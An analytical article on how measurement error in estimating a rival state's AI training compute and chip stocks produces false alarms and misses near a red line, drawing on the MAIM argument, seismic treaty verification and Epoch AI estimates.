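# Measurement uncertainty near a red line and the appearance of arbitrary enforcement

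## Red lines on quantities that can only be estimated

In international politics, a state draws a red line when it sets a limit and says it will respond with force, sabotage or sanctions if another state crosses it. Some red lines forbid acts that anyone can see, such as sending troops over a border. Others cap a quantity, such as the explosive power of an underground nuclear test or the computing power that goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The state that draws the line, the enforcer, usually cannot measure such a quantity directly, so it relies on an estimate of a true value that only the other state, the rival, is in a position to know. Measurement error matters little far from the limit, but close to it the enforcer's finding depends partly on that error and partly on what the rival did. A government that acts on such a finding can look as if it enforces its rule arbitrarily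 or uses the rule as an excuse.

In a hypothetical case, State A announces that it will sabotage any AI training run in State B that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From satellite images and purchase records, A's analysts conclude that B ran 32,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and the analysts assume that the chips averaged 40% of that maximum. That gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a tenth over the limit. Had the chips averaged 35%, the total would have been 0.97 × 10^26, just under it. B's engineers know which figure is right, but nobody in A does.

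If A attacks and the lower figure was the true one, A has acted on a false alarm, a finding that the rival crossed the limit when it did not. The opposite mistake is a miss, which happens if A assumes 35% when the chips really averaged 40%, and so fails to detect a crossing. Both mistakes can happen even when everyone is honest and the rule is clear.

### Vagueness, poor proxies and measurement error

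Arguments about numerical limits on AI often run together complaints that need different remedies.

One complaint is that the rule is vague. Developers train a model first on a mass of text (pretraining) and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Suppose pretraining took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took 4 × 10^25. Whether this run crossed 10^26 depends on whether reinforcement learning counts, which even perfect measurement would not settle. This question arose in practice when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had stayed below 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter backslashN (2026) relied on a separate clarification on social media to establish that the figure included reinforcement learning.

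Another complaint is that the quantity is a poor proxy for danger. A ceiling on computing power restrains dangerous systems only to the extent that computing power and danger are correlated, and the Anthropic disclosure is evidence that the correlation has weakened. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss strong models, and said that reliance on that figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the regulations.

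With measurement error, both sides agree on what the rule covers and why the quantity matters, but the enforcer cannot measure it accurately enough. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and according to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's.

To tell the complaints apart, imagine that B gives A complete and honest records of the run. If that settles the dispute, it was about measurement. If the two governments still disagree about whether the run crossed the line, the rule is vague. If they agree that it did, but A's own advisers doubt that the resulting model threatens anyone, the limit rests on a poor proxy. Measurement error is the concern here because better drafting does not fix it, and choosing a better proxy may make it worse. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do as well as at the size of training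 runs. That is sensible advice for a regulator with legal power over a company, but a foreign enforcer that can photograph a data center from orbit may have no access to the model inside.

### Why a state might draw a line on AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will use force or sabotage against each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

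Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every state behind the leader in developing superintelligence loses by waiting. If the leader loses control of the system, everyone's survival is at risk. If the leader keeps control, it gains what they call a strategic monopoly, a military advantage large enough to cancel even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other states will therefore act to disable the project before it finishes, and the expectation of sabotage should hold back every would-be leader. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the model of mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

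The paper describes a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, physical strikes, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. The paper says AI powers are already in this situation because sabotage is fairly easy and defense is not. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

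The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium that would start at some danger threshold. Armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper does recommend some cooperation to keep the standoff from leading to war. States should make the steps of the escalation ladder known to each other, place data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. More speculatively, the paper suggests AI inspectors that could examine a site and report only whether it complies.

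The paper argues that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, which makes the trigger a belief. The chapter on deterrence does not quantify "unacceptable", and elsewhere the paper lists defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or lasting technical solution. Critics have asked what happens when the belief is mistaken, but even a well-founded belief is an awkward trigger. A threat deters only if the threatened state can avoid punishment by stopping short of some point, and it cannot do that if the point exists only in its rival's judgment. Both sides therefore have a reason to want a numerical threshold.

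A red line could be set on at least three quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. A chip stockpile is the stock of specialized processors a country holds. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A benchmark score is a model's result on a standard set of test questions or tasks.

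Hendrycks and colleagues favor the first two. They call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, reporting a 96.5% correlation between the logarithm of training compute and a combined measure of performance. They also point out that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that governments can count and control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also considers training compute a useful proxy. The Anthropic disclosure weakens that case but does not refute it, because a strong correlation across many years of models is compatible with large differences between two models trained in the same month. Benchmark scores are closer to what the enforcer fears, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models approach full marks and the test no longer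 distinguishes between them. They propose a statistical method that places many benchmarks and models on one scale.

### Limits in law and limits under discussion

Governments have already written training-compute thresholds into law, though for milder purposes than a red line. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency at leading AI developers, uses a threshold of 10^26. The United States also used 10^26 to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

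These thresholds bind companies, which the regulator can order to hand over their figures. A company that crosses one faces obligations rather than an attack. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer study, which then informs any further measures. A false alarm under such a rule means unnecessary paperwork for a developer, while one under a red line could lead to an attack that destroys a country's data center.

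A fixed figure also becomes outdated. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the European threshold by the end of 2028. An enforcer that drew its red line there would soon have many runs to judge, and would have to move the line or accept that most of its rival's serious projects violated it.

American chip limits restrict what sellers may supply but set no ceiling on what China may own. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under license in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same report describes new Commerce Department restrictions that month, which also cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

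The other limits under discussion are proposals. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until methods for understanding and monitoring AI have reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and its logarithm is the "loss" that developers track during pretraining. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

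In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One relevant property of loss is that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

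Davidmanheim (2026) also raised a problem of units in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the day the proposal came out. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the second splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.8. The second model would cross a limit of 0.9 per token, and the first would not. The discrepancy comes from vagueness in the rule, not measurement error, since both numbers are exact. Setting the limit on loss per character would remove it.

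Pachocki's limits would rest on promises by companies. In October, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib made a proposal closer to a red line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement.

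### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have agreed to something more modest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to open a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September, amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft, officials were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

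During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave matching accounts of both points. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

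Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, whatever an AI system might decide. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

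The published terms of the September agreement contain no ceiling on either country's chips, training compute or AI capability, and no threat of force. Bessent described neither in November. On this evidence, a red line on AI like State A's is still hypothetical. A government could hold one privately, though, and if the MAIM argument is right, some already do but haven't put a number on it.

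## How random error and bias produce wrong findings near a limit

State A's analysts estimate State B's training run at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, 10% over the red line. The estimate's reliability depends on how large A's errors usually are and whether they fall in both directions or consistently in one.

Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. An analyst who counts chips from satellite photographs might count a few thousand too many in one and too few in another, and over many photographs the mistakes roughly cancel. Bias, or systematic error, pushes every estimate the same way. If A assumes that B's chips average 40% of their maximum speed when they really average 35%, every estimate comes out about 14% too high, however many photographs A takes.

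The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) assessed for the US Congress how well seismologists could measure underground explosions. It expresses the accuracy of a method as a factor of uncertainty, here written k. In 95 cases out of 100, the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. With k = 2, A's figure means that B's run probably used between 0.55 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations. That range extends from well within the limit to more than double it.

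### The chance of a wrong finding

A's figure is a product of several estimates, so percentage errors in them multiply too, and an estimate of twice the true value is about as likely as an estimate of half of it. The lognormal distribution has this property. It treats the logarithm of the error as following a bell curve:

estimate = true value × e^ε

Here ε is the random part. With no bias, its bell curve is centered on zero, and the standard deviation σ measures how wide the curve is. Since 95% of any bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, the definition of k fixes σ:

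σ = ln k / 1.96

where ln is the natural logarithm. For k = 2, σ is 0.693 / 1.96, or 0.354. A run of true size T then appears to exceed a limit L with probability

P(estimate > L) = Φ(ln(T/L) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a function that any spreadsheet has. For a run at 80% of the limit, ln 0.8 is −0.223. Dividing by 0.354 gives −0.63, and 26% of the curve lies below that point. So if B stays a full fifth under the limit, it still has about one chance in four of appearing to violate it.

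| True size of the run | Appears over the limit, k = 1.3 | k = 2 | k = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% | 26% | 37% |
| 90% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 125% | 95% | 74% | 63% |

The value k = 2 is illustrative. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of AI models, gives its best-supported compute figures a margin of a factor of 3 either way at 90% confidence, equivalent to about 3.7 at 95%. That grade also covers figures that developers publish themselves, so many of them are surely more accurate than the margin suggests. Still, k = 2 would be a good result for an outsider estimating a secretive rival's compute. The column for k = 1.3 is closer to the accuracy a company can achieve with its own records. European Union guidelines from 2025 require developers to estimate their training compute to within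 30%, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

A smaller k narrows the zone in which errors are common, but a run exactly at the limit is still equally likely to be found above or below it, however good the instruments are. With k = 2, a run at 125% of the limit appears to exceed it 74% of the time and is missed the other 26%.

The smallest percentages are the least reliable, so "under 0.1%" is best read as "rare". The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the bell curve roughly fits real measurements near the center but almost certainly not at the extremes.

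### Many runs, many chances of a false alarm

A red line on training compute would apply to every large run in the rival's country, so the chance of at least one wrong finding grows with the number of runs. Suppose B carries out ten separate runs, all at 80% of the limit. With k = 2, each has a 73.6% chance of appearing compliant. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten appear compliant is 0.736^10, or about 5%, so A has a 95% chance of wrongly finding at least one violation. With k = 1.3, that chance is still 39%.

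A country that stays far below the limit can still set off a false alarm if it trains many models. If it does fifty runs at half the limit, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 72%. Fifty runs is plausible, since Epoch AI projects that between tens and hundreds of models worldwide will have exceeded 10^26 operations by 2030, and a country that trains some of them will presumably train many others just below that size.

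The 95% chance of at least one false alarm depends heavily on the assumption that A's errors are independent across runs. If A makes the same mistake about all ten runs, for instance because it has the wrong speed for a chip that B uses everywhere, the chance drops to 26%, but any false alarm then makes all ten runs appear to exceed the limit. If the shared and separate errors are equally large, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. To most analysts, one excessive reading among ten looks like noise, while ten out of ten looks like a policy of cheating, even though a single wrong assumption in A's own spreadsheet may have produced it.

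### More data and the problem of bias

Measuring the same run repeatedly has a different effect from watching many runs. If A averages n independent measurements of one run on the logarithmic scale, σ shrinks by a factor of √n, so four measurements halve it. This helps if the error is purely random. The table below shows what happens to a compliant run at 80% of the limit when A's individual measurements have k = 2, first without bias and then with a bias that makes every measurement 40% too high.

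| Measurements averaged | False alarm, no bias | False alarm, estimates 40% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 63% |
| 4 | 10% | 74% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 90% |

With the bias, the measurements cluster around 112% of the limit instead of 80%, and averaging more of them brings the result closer to that wrong number. As measurements accumulate, the analysts become more confident and more likely to accuse an innocent rival.

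A bias of 40% is plausible. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of peak speed as the typical range for large training runs, so an analyst who assumes 42% for a developer that achieves 30% will overestimate its compute by 40% every time.

The overestimates of Anthropic's training compute that McCandlish described seem to be a real case of bias, since random errors alone would have made about as many estimates too low as too high. The cause may be that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. 凤凰网 also reported that Anthropic believes this, although it cannot see their data. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from the compute that other models needed to reach the same test scores. This method gives too high a figure each time for an unusually efficient developer. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency,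 but an outsider has to know the efficiency to do that.

An enforcer can correct for bias through calibration, by measuring something whose true size it already knows and adjusting later estimates by the error it finds. Anthropic's disclosure gives outside analysts only a partial calibration because "below 10^26" is a ceiling, not an exact figure. This calibration also may not apply to another country's developers. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about seismic calibration, which may hold only for a limited area around the test explosion because the rock changes farther away.

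Combining several methods reduces uncertainty only modestly, even if they are independent, meaning that the error in one gives no clue to the error in another. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that combining two independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of 2, gives a factor of 1.6, and adding a third of the same quality gives 1.5. For B's run at 80% of the limit, this lowers the chance of a false alarm from 26% to 19% and then 14%. Reducing the factor to 1.3 would take about seven independent methods, and that many are hard to find.

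The calculation covers only random error. State A's analysts had both satellite images and purchase records, but both are ways of counting chips, and the analysts multiplied the count by the same assumed 40% of peak speed. Agreement between the two sources would not reveal an error in that assumption. An independent check would have to avoid the assumption, for example by using a source inside B's laboratory who had seen the training logs.

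Analysts cannot always tell which kind of error they have. *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (Colclough, 1987) contrasts an orthodox theory, which keeps random and systematic errors apart, with one that treats every error as random. The Office of Technology Assessment described a compromise in which seismologists who could not determine a systematic error increased their estimate of random error to allow for it. This is reasonable for a single run, because an unknown bias and an unlucky reading leave A equally unsure about that run, and one value of k can cover both. It is misleading when A combines evidence, because the increased error looks as if it would average out, but the part that comes from bias will not.

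### Why honest observers disagree over the same reading

The calculations so far start from the true size of the run and give the chance of each reading. Governments instead see the reading and want to know the chance that the rival crossed the limit. That chance depends on what they believed before the reading.

Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing any measurement, that there is a 5% chance that B crossed. This is the observer's prior. Out of 1,000 runs like B's, the observer would expect 50 to have crossed and 950 to have complied. Suppose also that a piece of evidence appears in half of all crossings but only a tenth of compliant runs, which makes it five times as likely in a crossing. It will appear in 25 of the 50 crossings and 95 of the 950 compliant runs. Of the 120 runs with this evidence, 25 crossed, so an observer who sees it should now put the chance at about 21%.

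A second observer starts with a 50% probability that B crossed the limit. This observer expects to see the evidence in 250 of 500 crossings and 50 of 500 compliant runs, so the probability rises to 83%. Both observers reasoned correctly from the same facts, but one thinks B probably complied and the other is fairly sure that it cheated.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

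odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the limit was crossed than if it was not. A ratio of 5 changes the first observer's odds of a crossing from 1:19 to 5:19 and the second observer's from 1:1 to 5:1.

A reading close to the limit has a likelihood ratio much smaller than five. Suppose, for example, that B's run was at either 80% or 125% of the limit, and that A measures it once with k = 2.

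| A's estimate | Likelihood ratio | Observer who began at 5% | Observer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 7% | 58% |
| 1.57 × 10^26 | 5 | 21% | 83% |
| 2.0 × 10^26 | 12 | 39% | 92% |

A's actual estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 hardly changes either observer's mind. Anyone who treats it as proof was close to certain already.

Better instruments do not necessarily settle whether a run exceeded the limit. With k = 1.3, only about 5% of runs at 80% of the limit appear to exceed it, and an official might conclude from an excessive reading that B is 95% certain to have cheated. That confuses the chance that a compliant run produces an excessive reading with the chance that a run with an excessive reading was compliant. Among the first observer's 1,000 runs, about 48 of the 50 crossings would produce an excessive reading, and so would about 45 of the 950 compliant runs. Anyone who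 put the chance of a crossing at 5% before seeing an excessive reading should put it near 51% afterward.

The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated the point with a treaty that keeps each country on its own side of a frozen river. Someone finds marks on the ice. If the ice is thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless, the marks probably have another cause. If the ice is thick and there is something valuable on the other side, a crossing is a more natural explanation. The observer interprets the same marks differently depending on what they believe about the other country's motives.

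In principle, enough evidence brings the observers' estimates close together. After three independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of five, the observer who began at 5% reaches 87% and the other reaches 99%. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the readings are independent. An observer who suspects that A's analysts have B's chip speed wrong will treat the second and third readings as repetitions of the first, and has good reason to stay near 21%. The dispute is then about A's methods rather than B's conduct, and A, the enforcer, is defending its own work.

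### Whether random error helps a cheat

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that k = 2 does not let a rival cheat freely by up to a factor of two, because a cheat cannot predict random error. An explosion at twice the legal size, measured with a factor of 2, had only 1 chance in 40 of appearing legal. The chance that all would appear legal fell to 1 in 1,600 for two such explosions and 1 in 64,000 for three. The error was also as likely to make an explosion look bigger as smaller. By the same arithmetic, if B trains at twice the limit, there is about 1 chance in 8 that A's estimate will exceed three times the limit.

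This argument is strong against a rival that plans a series of large violations, though it assumes that the errors are independent. If all the error is shared, three runs escape as easily as one. The argument is weaker against a rival that needs only one modest violation. The same study conceded that a country might risk one or two tests inside the margin of error and explain them away if caught. If A tries to avoid false alarms by acting only on estimates above twice the limit, a single run at 125% of the limit escapes 91% of the time. A weapons program may need a series of tests to make a new warhead reliable, but one training run could be enough to produce the model that A fears.

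The argument also does not help the compliant rival, which can't predict the error any better than a cheat can. With k = 2, B must stay at half the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm on one run to 2.5%. To keep the chance that low over ten runs with independent errors, B must stay at about 37% of the limit, or about 69% even if k is only 1.3. In practice, a limit of 10^26 would stop a cautious government from doing much of what the limit officially allows.

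A party that wants to cheat can exploit a bias that it knows about and that runs in its favor. If B's engineers get their chips running at 50% of peak speed while A still assumes 40%, A's estimates will be a fifth too low, and B can train at 125% of the limit with an even chance of appearing to comply. B can discover the bias by comparing its own chip speeds with any figures A publishes, but A could miss it for years.

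## Estimating a rival's chips and training compute

State A's estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 operations began with a count of 32,000 chips that nobody in A had seen. Analysts infer such counts from factory output, sales, customs records, satellite images and electricity use, and then have to work out what the chips were doing. Each step adds errors, several of them systematic.

### Counting a country's chips

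The best place to count AI chips is the factory, because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines.

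The output of China's own factories is harder to estimate from abroad. An analyst might multiply the number of silicon wafers a factory processes by the number of chips on each wafer and by the yield, the share of chips that work. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers a year with 60 chips on each, a yield of 30% gives 180,000 working chips, and a yield of 50% gives 300,000. An analyst who has the yield wrong will probably repeat the mistake every year.

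Sales estimates avoid the problem of yield. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026.

Epoch AI has also tried to establish who owns the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

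One count gives China 1.12 million chips, although Huawei alone had sold 1.5 million. The two counts may have different dates, but different units probably explain more of the gap. A 910C performs like 0.76 of an H100, so Huawei's 907,000 910Cs make about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Its 910Bs are weaker and add less than 460,000. Huawei's total is therefore between 0.69 and 1.15 million H100-equivalents, which is compatible with the 1.12 million figure if that figure is in the same unit. With a red line at "1.3 million chips", China would be over the limit by the 1.5 million count but under it by the 1.12 million count.

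Totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's shipments. It also puts annual growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If a rival's stock grows at that pace, a six-month-old figure is nearly 40% too low.

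Customs records undercount a country's chip imports because smugglers falsify records or leave none. Analysts can add an allowance for smuggling based on the cases investigators have uncovered, but they do not know what share of all smuggling those cases represent. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented just outside China among the main resources that kept Chinese developers close to the American frontier, but does not quantify the smuggling.

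An analyst who includes the chips China rents abroad gets a total nearly twice as large as one who counts only the chips attributed to China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote access to foreign data centers at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the American restrictions of November, so the later figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Anthropic, for example, uses chips that belong to Google.

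Despite this uncertainty, it is clear who is ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, so Huawei would still be far behind if that estimate were off by a factor of two or three. But if a limit were set anywhere near China's actual stock, an error of that size would determine whether China appeared to be over it.

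### Finding a data center

National totals do not show whether a particular site could carry out a forbidden run. For that, an enforcer needs to locate the chips, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so the other 85% were not necessarily hidden.

Seen from above, a data center is distinguished by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers, yet fits on about 2,000 square meters. Few other buildings of that size have such towers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container.

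They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It comes from a single project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

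How much this matters depends on where the limit is. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each of three possible limits, assuming each H100-equivalent performs at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
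| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for single-site runs of 10^26 operations, since a site small enough to escape notice would take most of a year. They are much less useful at 10^25, the figure that Anthropic recommends to regulators, and of little use at 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed international agreements that would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. They argue that a limit has to come down as algorithms improve to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. A lower limit makes violations harder to find. A rival could also try to escape notice by spreading a run over several small sites.

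Electricity records are another clue because data centers draw a large, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An enforcer would also need help from the rival's power companies. Even the number of large data centers worldwide is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 sites above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. Those who made it thought it was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites.

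### Sizing a data center: the Horinger case

After analysts find a site, they still have to estimate how many chips it holds. Cottier and Bye did this for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

They bought high-resolution satellite photographs and recorded the type, size and number of the cooling units. From these they estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out the campus's North zone, whose buildings look nearly identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so those buildings were unlikely to hold many of them. That left four buildings with a combined capacity of 286 MW. Signs that buildings were running included moving fan blades in one image and apparent water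 vapor in another, though one of the four showed no signs of operation yet.

To estimate the number of chips from the campus's power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the models it was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If every chip worked on one training run at 40% of peak speed, the campus would reach 10^26 operations in 36 days on the central estimate, 80 days at the bottom of the interval and about 20 days at the top.

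The estimate depends heavily on the assumed type of chip. Nvidia's H100s need about 1 kilowatt each, so three buildings of equal size, with a combined capacity of about 215 MW, could run some 215,000 of them. Those chips would provide more than two and a half times the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own flagship campus with a competitor's chips, but an enforcer could not be so sure about another company's building. Smuggled Nvidia chips would look the same from orbit as Huawei chips that draw the same power.

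### From chips to a training run

Analysts have two ways to estimate training compute. If they know something about the hardware, they can use

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. State A used this method. If they know something about the model, they can use

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

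The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each parameter, processing one token of training text takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then only those active parameters count.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually needs more assumptions. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests comparing the two results to check a developer's declared figure. If the developer is secretive, an outsider often lacks the inputs for either method.

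The hardware method can easily attribute too many chips to one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and they do not spend all of that share on training one model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that costs a little over $200 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic spent in those three months. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other work, so the budget is weak evidence of the size of any one run.

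The number format is another source of error. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. An analyst who knows the chips, the dates and the utilization but not the format can still be wrong by a factor of two.

The other method depends on two figures that developers rarely publish, and by itself it covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. But the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. If it makes up half, an analyst who leaves it out will estimate only half of the true total.

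### Why outsiders overestimated Anthropic's models

Anthropic's disclosure that outsiders had overestimated its training compute is a rare check on these methods. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

In a similar earlier case, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on new models. According to Mollick's correction, which the programmer Willison quoted, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

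Commenting on backslashN's post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov explained how an outside estimate could have gone wrong. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models, a line of large Claude models, each took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The guess relied partly on Anthropic's profit margins, from which Nesov inferred the cost of running a model and then its size. After the disclosure, Nesov revised several inputs.

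| Input | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization when running the model | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.73 × 10^26 |

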